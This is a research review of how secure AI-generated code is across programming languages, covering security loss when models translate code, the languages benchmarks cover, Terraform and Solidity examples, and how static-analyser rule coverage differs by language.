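The model's Lua score more than doubled, but the other three fell. Ordinary fine-tuning can also raise scores in some languages and lower them in others. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama on Python examples with a common method that adjusts few parameters, its Python score rose from 36% to 42% and its Java score from 56% to 58%, but its Go score fell from 48% to 34%. If each language was tested on 50 problems, which would fit these scores, the model solved seven fewer problems in Go.

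Wu and colleagues suspect that models seldom see the same program in several languages. Code files usually contain one language, and programmers tend to use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby. In contrast, people write about similar subjects in English and French, and some web pages contain translations.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on one of three sets of 142,000 code examples before the reinforcement learning. The first set used a single language. The second used eight languages, with each problem appearing in only one of them. The third contained solutions to the same 3,111 problems in all eight. None of the sets included Go, PHP or Ruby.

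After reinforcement learning in C++ or Python, the model previously trained on matching programs transferred best to the three new languages. Its activations for equivalent programs in those languages were also more alike, especially in the middle layers. This is some of the best evidence that shared representations cause transfer, because the researchers changed the training data and both similarity and transfer increased. The matching programs could still have helped in some other way. A security version of the experiment could train a model on the same flaw and its repair in several languages, then train it further in Python alone and test it in a language not used in either stage.

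These results seem to conflict with SecPI, where all four models improved outside Python. One difference is that Wu and colleagues' model had to get better at solving difficult problems, whereas SecPI's models could already write many of the fixes and mainly had to check for risks, which they did in prose before writing any code. SecPI's models were also larger and trained to reason. Wu and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models that don't reason before answering, so the poor transfer they found may not apply to the models people now use for most coding.

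## Does code stay secure when a model translates it into another language?

A model that translates a program can reproduce the protections already in the original. If the original sends a user's text to the database through a parameterised query, the model only has to find the matching call in the new language. Translation therefore directly tests whether guidance in one language carries over to another.

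Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *When Code Crosses Borders* on 720 files in Java, PHP, C and C++, most of them from real projects with published vulnerabilities. The vulnerability was still present in 240 files and repaired in the other 480. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, translated the Java and PHP files into both Python and Go, and the C and C++ files into Rust, producing 6,000 translations in total. Two security researchers judged each translation independently, and a third settled disagreements. Static analysers would have been a poor substitute, since CodeQL caught only 29% of the vulnerable files in a trial on 60 Python translations.

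A perfectly faithful translator would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

| Translation | Repaired files that became vulnerable | Vulnerable files that stayed vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| Java to Go | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Python | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| PHP to Go | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 18.2% | 54.5% |
| All | 36.9% | 65.4% |

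Translations of repaired files were vulnerable 28.5 percentage points less often than translations of vulnerable files, so the security of the original code makes a difference. But more than a third of the repaired files still lost their protection in translation. The paper's headline range, 28.6% to 45% across the five models, covers only the repaired files, not all 6,000 translations.

Only 63% of the translations did the same job as the original code. The table includes the ones that didn't, so these figures aren't vulnerability rates for working translations alone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may lose fewer protections.

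Models lost protection against cross-site scripting most often, in 48.7% of translations, followed by protection against SQL injection, at 43.0%. In SQL code, the most common mistake was leaving out the secure call. Some translations turned a prepared statement in Java into a Python query built by concatenating strings, which did the same thing on ordinary input but was no longer safe.

In a smaller test on 67 files, a general instruction to avoid common vulnerabilities helped only a little, reducing the number of newly vulnerable translations by 25% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for DeepSeek V3. Adding expert reports on flaws in similar code reduced that number by about a third for both models.

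### A study that found an improvement

The translation experiment in *SoK*, the survey of AI-for-code security, seems to contradict this. Six models translated 199 working programs from Python, JavaScript and C into Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, producing about 5,000 translations. People had written the originals for five security-related tasks, some with help from an AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found flaws in 80.3% of the originals and 65.0% of the translations.

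Some of the details are uncertain. According to the dataset's own labels, 76.2% of the original programs are vulnerable, but its description lists 143 secure programs and 56 insecure ones, which would be 28%. The two counts may be swapped, since reversing them would give 72%. Claude also judged its own translations, but it didn't obviously favour them, since it rated 65.2% of them vulnerable, almost exactly the average.

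The two studies mainly differ in where they started. Most programs in *SoK* were already flawed, and a program with no protection has none to lose. The share of vulnerable programs after translation is

**p × k + (1 − p) × n**

where *p* is the share of the originals that are vulnerable, *k* is the share of those that stay vulnerable, and *n* is the share of secure programs that become vulnerable. For Chang and colleagues' models, *k* was 65.4% and *n* was 36.9%. If 80.3% of their files had been vulnerable, as in *SoK*, translation would have reduced the share to about 60%. If only 20% had been vulnerable, it would have more than doubled the share, to 43%.

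Translation breaks even on security when about 52% of the original code is vulnerable. For C and C++ to Rust, the figure is about 29%, so translation can improve security even when most of the original code is sound. These estimates are rough because the studies used different languages and weaknesses, and a translation can remove one flaw while adding another. But they show that the same models can fix flaws in insecure code and introduce them into secure code.

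Translation removed some kinds of flaws. In one task, C programs converted integers to text. Translating them into Python removed the integer overflows, because Python's ordinary integers can't overflow. Many of the Python programs for signing messages used an insecure source of random numbers, and the models consistently replaced it with a secure one when translating them. None of the target languages required this change, so it came from the models' own habits.

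But SQL injection persisted in every language, and several models made the SQL programs more vulnerable even when translating them into Rust. The security of programs for encryption and restricting file access changed little. Translation into C, where models also write the most vulnerable new code, tended to add flaws such as buffer overflows.

Translation reliably removes a flaw when the new language makes that flaw impossible, even if the model didn't notice it. But general-purpose languages don't determine which users may read a file or which text is safe to put on a web page, so the model has to rebuild those protections itself.

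### One length check with two jobs

A single line of code can contain both kinds of protection. This invented C function stores a user's display name in a buffer with room for 32 bytes and the zero that marks the end of the text:

```c
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *name) {
    size_t n = strlen(name);
    if (n > 32) return -1;          // the length check
    memcpy(u->name, name, n + 1);
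    return 0;
}
```

A natural translation into Rust might be:

```rust
fn set_name(user: &mut User, name: &str) {
    user.name = name.to_string();
}
```

And into Python:

```python
def set_name(user, name):
    user.name = name
```

Both languages set aside as much memory as the name needs, so the buffer overflow can't happen even without the check. But the check also limited names to 32 bytes, and neither translation does. An attacker could now submit enormous names until the server runs out of memory, or break another part of the program that relies on the limit.

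In Rust, the model can restore the limit by rejecting the name if `name.len() > 32`. In Python, the check should be `len(name.encode()) > 32`, because C counts bytes. The simpler `len(name) > 32` is slightly wrong because it counts characters, and 32 characters can take up to 128 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding.

A Rust translation could also keep the fixed 32-byte buffer and drop the check. Rust would then stop the program instead of overwriting memory, so the attacker could crash it.

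The C function `buffer_append_n` adds at most a given number of bytes to a buffer. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) found that the Rust version from a system called His2Trans ignores that limit. Given "hello" and a limit of one byte, the C function adds "h", but the Rust function adds the whole word. The Rust code is memory-safe, but a program that used the limit to hold back part of a text would now reveal that part.

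### What Rust fixes and what it leaves

*C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) explains that programmers can opt out of Rust's guarantees with the keyword `unsafe`, which lets them use raw pointers much as in C but leaves them to prevent memory errors themselves. C2Rust, a translator that follows fixed rules, produces mostly unsafe code because it keeps C's pointers. Language models write Rust more like people do, but they make more mistakes than C2Rust.

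Chang and colleagues report that 16.7% of C-to-Rust cases introduced vulnerabilities and that 58.3% failed to apply Rust's safety mechanisms. The 16.7% can't cover all five models, because their combined rate was 18.2%. It matches GPT-4o's result, which would be 20 of the 120 repaired files. The paper doesn't state what the 58.3% is a share of, though 70 of the same 120 files would fit.

Chang and colleagues also report a vulnerability rate of 16.7% among translations that bypassed Rust's safety checks and zero among those that used only safe Rust. If 16.7% is the overall rate, both figures can be correct only if every translation bypassed the checks. If all 20 vulnerable translations were among the 70 that bypassed the checks, the rate in that group would be 29%. Safe Rust plausibly did better, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

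The newer *AdaTrans* (2026) reports a far lower rate of unsafe code. An `unsafe` block appeared in 1.19% of its successful translations, compared with 1.05% for a model with a plain prompt. The programs were short, LeetCode-style exercises, which need less of C's pointer manipulation than real projects do. Chang and colleagues may also have counted other failures to use Rust's protections.

Models remove memory errors much more often than older rule-based tools do when translating C to Rust. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran four translation tools on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory bug. After a model had repaired compilation errors, 413 of the 464 Rust programs compiled, and 236 of those no longer had the original bug. The two tools that use language models removed it in 193 of 221 programs, compared with 43 of 192 for the two that don't. The four tools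 also introduced 77 new bugs, 63 of them from the tools without language models. The test may have been too easy for the models, since at least one faulty function was named `bad`.

Results are similar for larger programs. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then translated it into Rust with no unsafe code. The translation eliminated 14 of the vulnerabilities and turned four into less serious failures, mostly crashes. The remaining two let an attacker exhaust the program's stack, a limited area of memory that Rust programs also have. Claude may have known the published fixes, so its training data, rather than Rust, may explain some of the improvement.

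Rust only partly protects against integer overflow. In test builds, an overflow normally stops the program, but in the builds users receive, the number silently wraps around, as one of the mujs vulnerabilities showed. *SafeTrans* (2025) found that arithmetic overflows often remained after translation because the models hadn't used Rust's checked arithmetic. In safe Rust, the wrong number can't corrupt memory, but it can still produce an incorrect price or limit.

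A memory error can even survive in valid Rust. *A Star is Reborn* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the PHP interpreter that leaves a variable pointing to memory the program has already released. A straightforward Rust version might store values in numbered slots, and the variable would then hold the number of a released slot. If the program next put a database password in that slot, the web page could print it. Rust's checks would not catch the error because the slot is valid to read.

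Li and colleagues found that at least 56 of 173 known memory flaws in an old version of PHP involved this general kind of error, which safe Rust alone doesn't prevent. Their own Rust rewrite handled all 173 safely, but they had guided it with a formal model of which values each operation may touch, so in effect they had to write down a protection that wasn't explicit in the C code.

### Tests and reviewers often miss the loss

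A lost protection usually has no effect on ordinary input. The translated `set_name` works for every normal name, and only a test with an overlong name would reveal the problem. Hassnain re-tested the published output of 11 C-to-Rust systems and found 160 defects, many of them unrelated to security. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of those cases, the check never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposed the defect. His2Trans, for example, ran 14 tests on the buffer library, and none called `buffer_append_n`.

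Human review is the usual safeguard. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026), a report on a US government programme to automate this kind of translation, concludes that human judgment "remains essential". But Chang and colleagues found that people are also poor at spotting these flaws. They showed eight translated samples to 30 participants with varied programming and security experience, whose average accuracy was 49.6%. Random guessing would be about as accurate if each question was a choice between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable".

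Senior developers were right 67.2% of the time but took an average of 639 seconds, against 245 for juniors. Few teams could spend ten minutes on every file of a large project. With only eight samples, one or two unusually hard ones could have lowered everyone's score.

If the original program has a known vulnerability, running the same attack on the translation is a more dependable check. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues ran the original attack inputs against both the C and Rust versions of mujs, then compared the code by hand. The same method would work for a program that was repaired before translation, since the old attack should still fail afterward.

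## Which languages have been tested, and what is known about the rest?

Most of what researchers know about the security of generated code comes from a few languages. Six of the seven benchmarks in the table below include Python, and none includes Swift, Kotlin or shell scripts.

*SECODEPLT* (2024) presents a benchmark in which models write code, look for flaws and repair them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, built their benchmark from past vulnerabilities in the software of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Osebe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSUIT Bench*, automated the writing of tasks and tests to cover many more types of weakness. Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, show a model a vulnerable function and its repaired version and ask it to pick one instead of writing code.

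The last two rows are training data: the Python problems that SecPI took from KodCode, and DiverseVul, a collection of vulnerable functions.

| Set | Languages | Tasks | CWEs | How it judges security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 119, writing | 31 | Exploit tests |
| BaxBench | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | 392, writing | 13 | Exploit tests |
| SECODEPLT | C, C++, Java, Python | About 5,900, writing, detection and repair | 44 | Mostly exploit tests |
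| SecCodeBench-V2 | C/C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | 98, writing and repair | 22 | Mostly exploit tests, some model judges |
| AutoSUIT | C/C++, Java, Python | Writing, completion and repair | 232 | Unit tests |
| TOSSS | C/C++, Java | 1,000, choosing | Uses CVEs instead | Known repair |
| Veracode | C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | 80, writing | 4 | Static analyser |
| KodCode in SecPI | Python | 1,327 problems | – | – |
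| DiverseVul | C, C++ | Functions | – | – |

Python is in seven of the nine sets, C or C++ in six, Java in five, JavaScript in four and Go in three. C#, PHP, Ruby and Rust are in one each. BaxBench covers the most languages, but 11 of its 14 frameworks are for Go, JavaScript or Python, which leaves 28 tasks each for PHP, Ruby and Rust.

Test coverage of specialized languages is no better. One benchmark in *SECODEPLT*'s comparison, SecLLMHolmes, includes Verilog, a language for designing chips, but it mainly tests whether models can find flaws in existing code. None of the nine sets includes a language for industrial controllers.

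The same comparison lists PrimeVul, the dataset used for SRCode's reinforcement learning, as containing only C and C++. If SRCode had no other source of examples, its small gain in Python came from transfer.

The same languages keep recurring partly because of how benchmarks test code. Ten of the 15 earlier benchmarks that Damie and colleagues reviewed rely at least partly on a static analyser, so they can only include languages that the analyser supports. The supply of known vulnerabilities also limits the choice of languages. TOSSS draws on MegaVul, a dataset of about 17,000 vulnerable functions, all in C, C++ or Java. The TOSSS method would work for any language, but only after people had found and fixed enough vulnerabilities in code written in that language.

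### A long list of weaknesses can hide gaps

A benchmark with 22 weaknesses and five languages seems to offer 110 combinations to compare. SecCodeBench-V2 has a case for only 37 of them.

| Language | Cases | Weaknesses with at least one case, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 53 | 18 |
| C/C++ | 15 | 5 |
| Go | 13 | 6 |
| Python | 13 | 6 |
| JavaScript | 4 | 2 |

Some gaps make sense because three of the weaknesses are memory errors, which mostly can't happen outside C and C++. But even without the 12 combinations that pair those weaknesses with other languages, 61 of the remaining 98 pairs of weakness and language have no case. All 12 cases on XML external entities, a flaw in which an XML document makes the program fetch other files, are in Java, though Python programs can have this flaw too. Only command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command, has a case in every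 language.

Thirteen of the 37 combinations have only one case. JavaScript has four cases, two of them critical. Chen and colleagues weight the cases by severity, so a model that always fails one of the critical cases loses a third of its JavaScript score.

CWEval has a milder version of this problem. Its 31 weaknesses and five languages make 155 combinations, so its 119 tasks leave at least 36 untested. Go has 19 tasks, so it covers at most 19 of the weaknesses. However, Peng and colleagues made these gaps fairly easy to fill. They avoided third-party libraries where they could, had a language model translate tasks between languages, and corrected the results by hand.

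BaxBench has no untested combinations, because the same attacks work in every framework. Adding a language would require a new framework but no new tests. Vero and colleagues still warn against reading much into the number of CWEs, since some CWEs overlap and some are much more serious than others.

SECODEPLT has many samples in every language, but they come from different sources. It uses handwritten tasks for Python, tasks adapted from real vulnerabilities for C and C++, and tasks from the Juliet test suite for Java, with function names such as `good` and `bad` disguised. A difference in scores between Python and Java could therefore come from the source of the tasks. The total of 5,900 samples also includes many near-copies, made by having a model reword the request or by renaming variables in the code.

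AutoSUIT covers the most weaknesses, with 232. Osebe and colleagues found that models do well on the weaknesses at the top of the usual rankings and worse on those further down. Benchmarks that test only the best-known weaknesses therefore probably make models look safer than they are, even in Python. AutoSUIT can't show whether less common languages have the same problem, because it covers only C/C++, Java and Python.

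TOSSS tests whether models can tell a repaired function from a vulnerable one. Across 14 models, the average score without any mention of security was 0.756 in C and C++ and 0.740 in Java, where random guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.866 and 0.846. If models can recognize unsafe Java about as well as unsafe C, their low pass rate in Veracode's Java tests probably has more to do with what they write by default than with failing to recognize unsafe code. But a repaired function often differs from the vulnerable one by an added check, so a model that just picks the version with more checks would also do well on TOSSS.

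### Rare and unseen languages

In languages that a model has hardly seen, the first problem is getting code to run at all. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested four models in nine languages, including Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable or public versions appeared only in 2024. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two from the Qwen family. Each wrote ten solutions to every problem. These are the results on the hardest of the three benchmarks, which has the same 227 problems in each language:

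| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Correct solutions, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | About 1% |

How well a model does in a language depends on more than the amount of data available. Three of the four models did better in Lua than in R, although R has nearly twice as many repositories, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python helps. Similarity to other languages also helped models with easier problems in MoonBit. They could write a function for the volume of a cube because its body, `return l * l * l;`, also works in Java and Rust.

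Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning the code broke the language's grammar and couldn't run. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as much as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In most of the other languages, the share was below 10%.

This makes vulnerability counts misleading. If half of all working programs were vulnerable in every language, a model that succeeds in 80% of attempts in Python and 1% in Gleam would write 80 times as many working but vulnerable programs in Python, and Gleam would look far safer than it is.

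Security training could do almost nothing for Gleam in this example, since the func-sec rate can't exceed 1% until the model learns to write the language. But the better models already write mostly working code in Haskell or R, so insecure code is a separate problem in those languages, and none of the nine sets in the first table measures it.

It becomes a separate problem in new languages too as soon as someone teaches a model to write them. Giagnorio and colleagues did this by training a base model, one that only predicts text, on public Gleam or MoonBit code. They then added the ability to follow instructions without further training, by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

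**new model = base model trained on Gleam + (instruction-following model − original base model)**

The share of correct solutions on the hardest benchmark rose above 25%. The researchers see this as a cheap option for companies with their own in-house programming languages. Such a company would soon have working generated code, but no public benchmark for testing whether that code is secure.

The same arithmetic could test whether security habits transfer. Researchers could add security training in Python to the model on the left of the brackets, then measure whether the Gleam code becomes more secure as well as more often correct.

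Newer models may not need any of this. The four models in the study are from 2024 and 2025. An agent that can read the documentation and run the compiler could correct many syntax errors by itself, but it would still have to choose the safe library call, and a compiler usually accepts the unsafe one too.

### Configuration code

Much of the code that developers now generate isn't a program in the usual sense. A Terraform file lists the cloud resources that a company wants, such as storage, networks and encryption keys, and the Terraform tool creates them. A file can be insecure because of what it leaves out:

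```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "company-reports"
}
```

This is a request to Amazon for a storage bucket, with no settings for who may read it, how to encrypt it or whether to log access. A model has to add those settings unprompted.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform for 17 common jobs. The prompts either left security out, gave general guidelines such as using encryption and blocking public access, or spelled out the settings that two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, look for. Each model wrote 170 files at each level. The table shows how many passed Trivy, counting only valid files for jobs that the model managed at all three levels. (The study calls the first model Claude Opus 4, but its endpoint was the one for Opus 4.5.)

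| Model | Security not mentioned | General guidelines | Detailed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 |

By default, these models rarely applied whatever they had learned about security elsewhere to Terraform, but they often could when given guidelines. The general guidelines named remedies without giving the Terraform settings, and Claude found the right settings in 105 files. The four small open models in the study passed Trivy in almost no files even with detailed settings, so reminding them about security wasn't enough.

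GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed settings than with general guidelines. It attempted more complicated designs and sometimes wrote an encryption key and a log that each required the other to exist first, which Terraform rejects. Because Vargas and colleagues scanned only valid files, the scores leave out many of the attempts where security was hardest to get right.

Checkov was much stricter. No file from the three large models passed it when the prompt didn't mention security, and even with detailed settings Claude passed only 31 of 134 times. These results probably overstate the danger, because the two most common failures, missing event notifications and missing copies in a second region, don't give an attacker a way in.

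People also write configuration files that fail scans, so Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 634 files written by people as well as 1,196 written by models. The files were in Terraform and three other formats. Shaw counted findings per resource, because a file with more resources has more that can go wrong. Even this rate depends on the number of resources. It was 4.5 in human files with one resource and 1.1 in those with 20 or more.

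Among files of similar size, the models' code had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource as the human code. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for the largest files, where the difference could have been due to chance. All 12 model configurations had ratios between 3.2 and 3.9.

Of Shaw's 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so the models were partly following instructions. Without those prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human files. Only 15 prompts left security out entirely. For those, the ratio was 4.0, but another researcher who sorted the prompts differently got 2.5. The models seem to write less secure configuration than the people in this sample, whose files came from public repositories and may have been better than average. It is unclear how much of the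 gap comes from the models' own habits.

Training data for this kind of code is starting to appear. *GenSIaC* (2025) introduced a dataset for teaching models to recognize and avoid insecure configuration.

### One study of 27 languages

IOActive, a security consulting company, covered far more languages than any of the benchmarks above. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, reports on its test of 27 models and coding tools with 730 prompts that didn't mention security. The company's own automated detectors then checked the 19,710 files for vulnerabilities. Some of the results:

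| Language | Prompts | Files the detectors called vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile | 15 | 97.8% |
| JSON | 2 | 90.7% |
| Terraform | 16 | 71.8% |
| Python | 151 | 60.5% |
| PHP | 20 | 50.6% |
| Java | 51 | 44.3% |
| Bash | 10 | 39.3% |
| Rust | 23 | 39.0% |
| Go | 26 | 35.2% |
| C | 11 | 18.5% |
| Solidity | 11 | 0.3% |

These results are not a reliable ranking of languages because each language had different prompts. The prompts for Dockerfiles, which describe how to package a program with everything it needs, all tested container security. One C prompt, about passwords and keys written into the code, accounted for 21 of the 55 vulnerable C files. C therefore comes out as one of the safest languages and Python as one of the worst, the reverse of their positions on CWEval, where both languages face many of the same weaknesses.

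Some of the most striking percentages come from a single prompt. Flood reports that JavaScript code was vulnerable to SQL injection 100% of the time and concludes that generated database code in JavaScript "universally lacks parameterized queries". That 100% is 27 files out of 27, produced by giving one prompt to 27 models and tools.

The detectors may also be too strict in places. They flagged insecure cryptography in every relevant file in C++, C#, Go, Java, PHP and Rust, whichever model wrote it, whereas models passed most of the weak-cryptography tasks in Veracode's test. The tasks differ, but such a uniform result may mean that the detectors are flagging something other than a real flaw.

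The report also contradicts itself. It gives Python's vulnerability rate as 33.7% in one place, 43.4% in another and 60.5% in the table of languages. It gives Rust's rate as both 15.2% and 39.0%. Flood explains the difference only for Rust, saying that the lower figure covers memory errors alone. The summary calls memory safety "100% secure", but the list of the most common vulnerabilities reports buffer overflows in 61.1% of the files that tested for them.

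IOActive also did not check whether the code worked. StarCoder2, an older open model with 15 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5.4, possibly because its programs did less and so contained less for the detectors to flag.

The high rate for Terraform is more believable because it agrees with the two studies of configuration code. The figures for PHP and Bash are much harder to check because the seven benchmarks have little PHP and no Bash. IOActive has published its prompts, generated code and detectors, so other researchers could run the programs and compare languages on the weaknesses they share.

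### Smart contracts

Of the languages in the table, Solidity most needs a second look. Programmers use it to write smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Mistakes in them are unusually costly because anyone can read a deployed contract and send requests to it, and its owners can rarely change it.

IOActive's detectors found one vulnerable file among 297 Solidity files. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion after testing GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' contracts frequently had severe, exploitable flaws, even when they compiled and worked as intended, and the study found them unfit to deploy without a thorough security review.

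The two studies may simply have looked for different things. The only flaw that IOActive's detectors caught was an integer overflow, which recent versions of Solidity prevent by default. Reentrancy is a better test of what a model knows about smart contracts:

```solidity
function withdraw() external {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");  // pays first
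    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                          // updates too late
}
```

The receiver of the payment can be a contract, and paying it runs its code. An attacker's contract can then call `withdraw` again. Its balance isn't zero yet, so it gets paid again, and it can repeat this until the money runs out. In 2016 an attacker exploited this kind of flaw to take millions of dollars from a project called The DAO. The simplest fix is to set the balance to zero before paying.

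Do and colleagues also describe logic flaws, such as a bad pricing formula, where the contract runs as written but its design loses money. A detector that looks for known patterns would usually miss these flaws.

Security training in Python seems unlikely to help much with reentrancy, because ordinary Python code gives a model little chance to learn that a payment in Solidity can hand control to the recipient. The fix only swaps the order of two steps, which a model could do in any language, but it needs that knowledge to see that the order matters.

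## How well do code scanners cover each language, and how does that distort the results?

A static code scanner can report only the flaws it has rules for, and most rules work in a single language. When a scanner finds little wrong with Rust or PHP code, the code may be secure, or the scanner may have very few rules for that language. A shortage of rules may be why IOActive's detectors found almost nothing wrong with Solidity code.

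### From source to sink

Many security rules follow data through a program. A source is a place where outside data comes in, and a sink is a call where that data could do harm. This Python code for Flask, a web framework, has one of each:

```python
email = request.args.get("email")                              # source
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cur.execute(query)                                             # sink
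```

A rule for SQL injection reports any path from a source to the text of a query, unless the value passes through a step that makes it harmless, such as conversion to a number. In a parameterised query, the email address never becomes part of the query text, so the rule has no path to report.

According to GitHub's *Code scanning with CodeQL*, the company's CodeQL analyser turns a program into a database and then runs rules, which GitHub calls queries, on it. Each match becomes an alert.

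Here is the same flaw in Go:

```go
email := r.URL.Query().Get("email")
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

A programmer who can spot a SQL injection in Python can probably spot the same flaw in Go, but an analyser built for Python can't parse Go. To add support, someone has to write a component that converts Go code into a database the analyser can query. They also have to record that `r.URL.Query().Get` returns text an attacker controls and that `db.Query` runs its first argument as a SQL command, and then write a Go version of the rule.

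Much of that work has to be repeated for each new library. If the program gets the email address through a web framework that nobody has described to the analyser, the analyser can't identify the start of the path and raises no alert. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* lists the libraries that CodeQL's developers have explicitly checked it against. The list has 64 libraries for Python, including 20 for databases, and three for C and C++, none of them for databases. CodeQL has a SQL injection rule for C and C++, so it must recognize some database calls that the list leaves out. Users can also add descriptions of their own libraries.

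Benchmarks that ask for a single function can also distort the results. If the function receives `email` as an argument and concatenates it into a SQL query, the code contains no source of untrusted input, so an ordinary SQL injection rule will usually report nothing. GitHub's *Java and Kotlin queries for CodeQL analysis* includes an extra rule for a query "built by concatenation with a possibly-untrusted string", which might still catch the flaw. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* has no such rule for SQL, so the same function could count as vulnerable in Java and secure in Python.

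### How many rules each language has

GitHub publishes a list of security rules for each language that CodeQL supports. Of the lists counted here, the one for Java and Kotlin is the longest, and *Built-in queries for Rust analysis* is the shortest. Semgrep, which makes an analyser of the same name, publishes approximate counts of the "Pro" rules in its commercial product. The table shows both sets of counts and how far Semgrep's commercial product can follow data through a program.

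| Language | CodeQL security rules | Libraries CodeQL lists | Semgrep Pro rules | Semgrep follows data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | About 110, with Kotlin | 20 | 190+ | Across files |
| JavaScript | 100, with TypeScript | 37 | 250+ | Across files |
| C and C++ | 87 | 3 | 150+ | Across files |
| Python | 48 | 64 | 710+ | Across files |
| Go | 34 | 42 | 80+ | Across files |
| Rust | 18 | 36 | 40+ | Across functions |
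| PHP | Unsupported | – | 50+ | Across functions |
| Scala | Unsupported | – | Community rules only | Across functions |
| Terraform | Unsupported | – | Community rules only | Across functions |
| Bash, Lua, R, Solidity | Unsupported | – | Possibly none | Experimental support |

The CodeQL lists belong to slightly different releases, so some of the current numbers may be higher.

Python has far more Semgrep rules than any other language but fewer than half as many CodeQL rules as JavaScript, partly because some rules cover more than others. One CodeQL rule for SQL injection in Python can cover all 20 database libraries, while another analyser might need several rules to do the same job. Some rules also apply to only one kind of program. For example, 17 of the Java rules have "Android" in their names and don't help with scanning a web server. A difference of 10 or 20 rules therefore means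 little, but these factors can't easily explain the gap between Python's 710 rules and Rust's 40.

CodeQL also supports C#, Ruby, Swift and GitHub Actions workflows (the files that automate jobs on GitHub). PHP is probably its most important omission. GitHub lists PHP and Scala among the unsupported languages and warns that scanning such code may produce no alerts, which is also the result secure code would produce.

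Semgrep covers more languages, but its support is more mature for some than for others. The top level, "generally available", requires that Semgrep can read at least 99% of a language's code and has at least ten Pro rules for it, yet Scala and Terraform have that label with only community rules. For experimental languages, the threshold for reading code is 90%, and there may be no Pro rules. Julia, Dockerfiles and the four languages in the last row of the table are experimental. Semgrep's *Supported languages* page lists Elixir, a language for web services, as generally available, but another of the company's pages lists it as beta. Neither company lists Haskell, Perl or PowerShell.

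How far an analyser can follow data matters as much as how many rules it has. Semgrep's free Community Edition analyses one function at a time, so it can't connect a source in one function to a sink in another. The commercial product can connect them in PHP, but its documentation lists analysis across files for Python and Java and not for PHP. BaxBench's PHP applications span several files, so Semgrep might miss a flaw there that it would catch in a Python application of the same design.

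### One weakness at a time

The total number of rules doesn't show which weaknesses they cover. This table shows whether CodeQL has at least one security rule with the CWE number of each weakness:

| Weakness | C/C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
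| Log injection (CWE-117) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response splitting (CWE-113) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Signature checks (CWE-347) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If researchers had judged CWEval's programs with CodeQL instead of exploit tests, Python could have ranked worst of the benchmark's five languages, because response splitting was common in all five but CodeQL has a rule for it only in Python. GitHub's *C and C++ queries for CodeQL analysis* lists mostly rules about memory, numbers and dangerous C functions, so C would have looked better than it is on four of these six weaknesses.

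A "yes" doesn't guarantee that the rule detects the right mistake. The signature rules in GitHub's *Go queries for CodeQL analysis* and *JavaScript and TypeScript queries for CodeQL analysis* flag programs that never verify a token. The vulnerable CWEval programs verified the token with the right key but accepted more algorithms than they should have. CodeQL would probably pass most of them, so its results might not show the large difference between Go and Python on this weakness.

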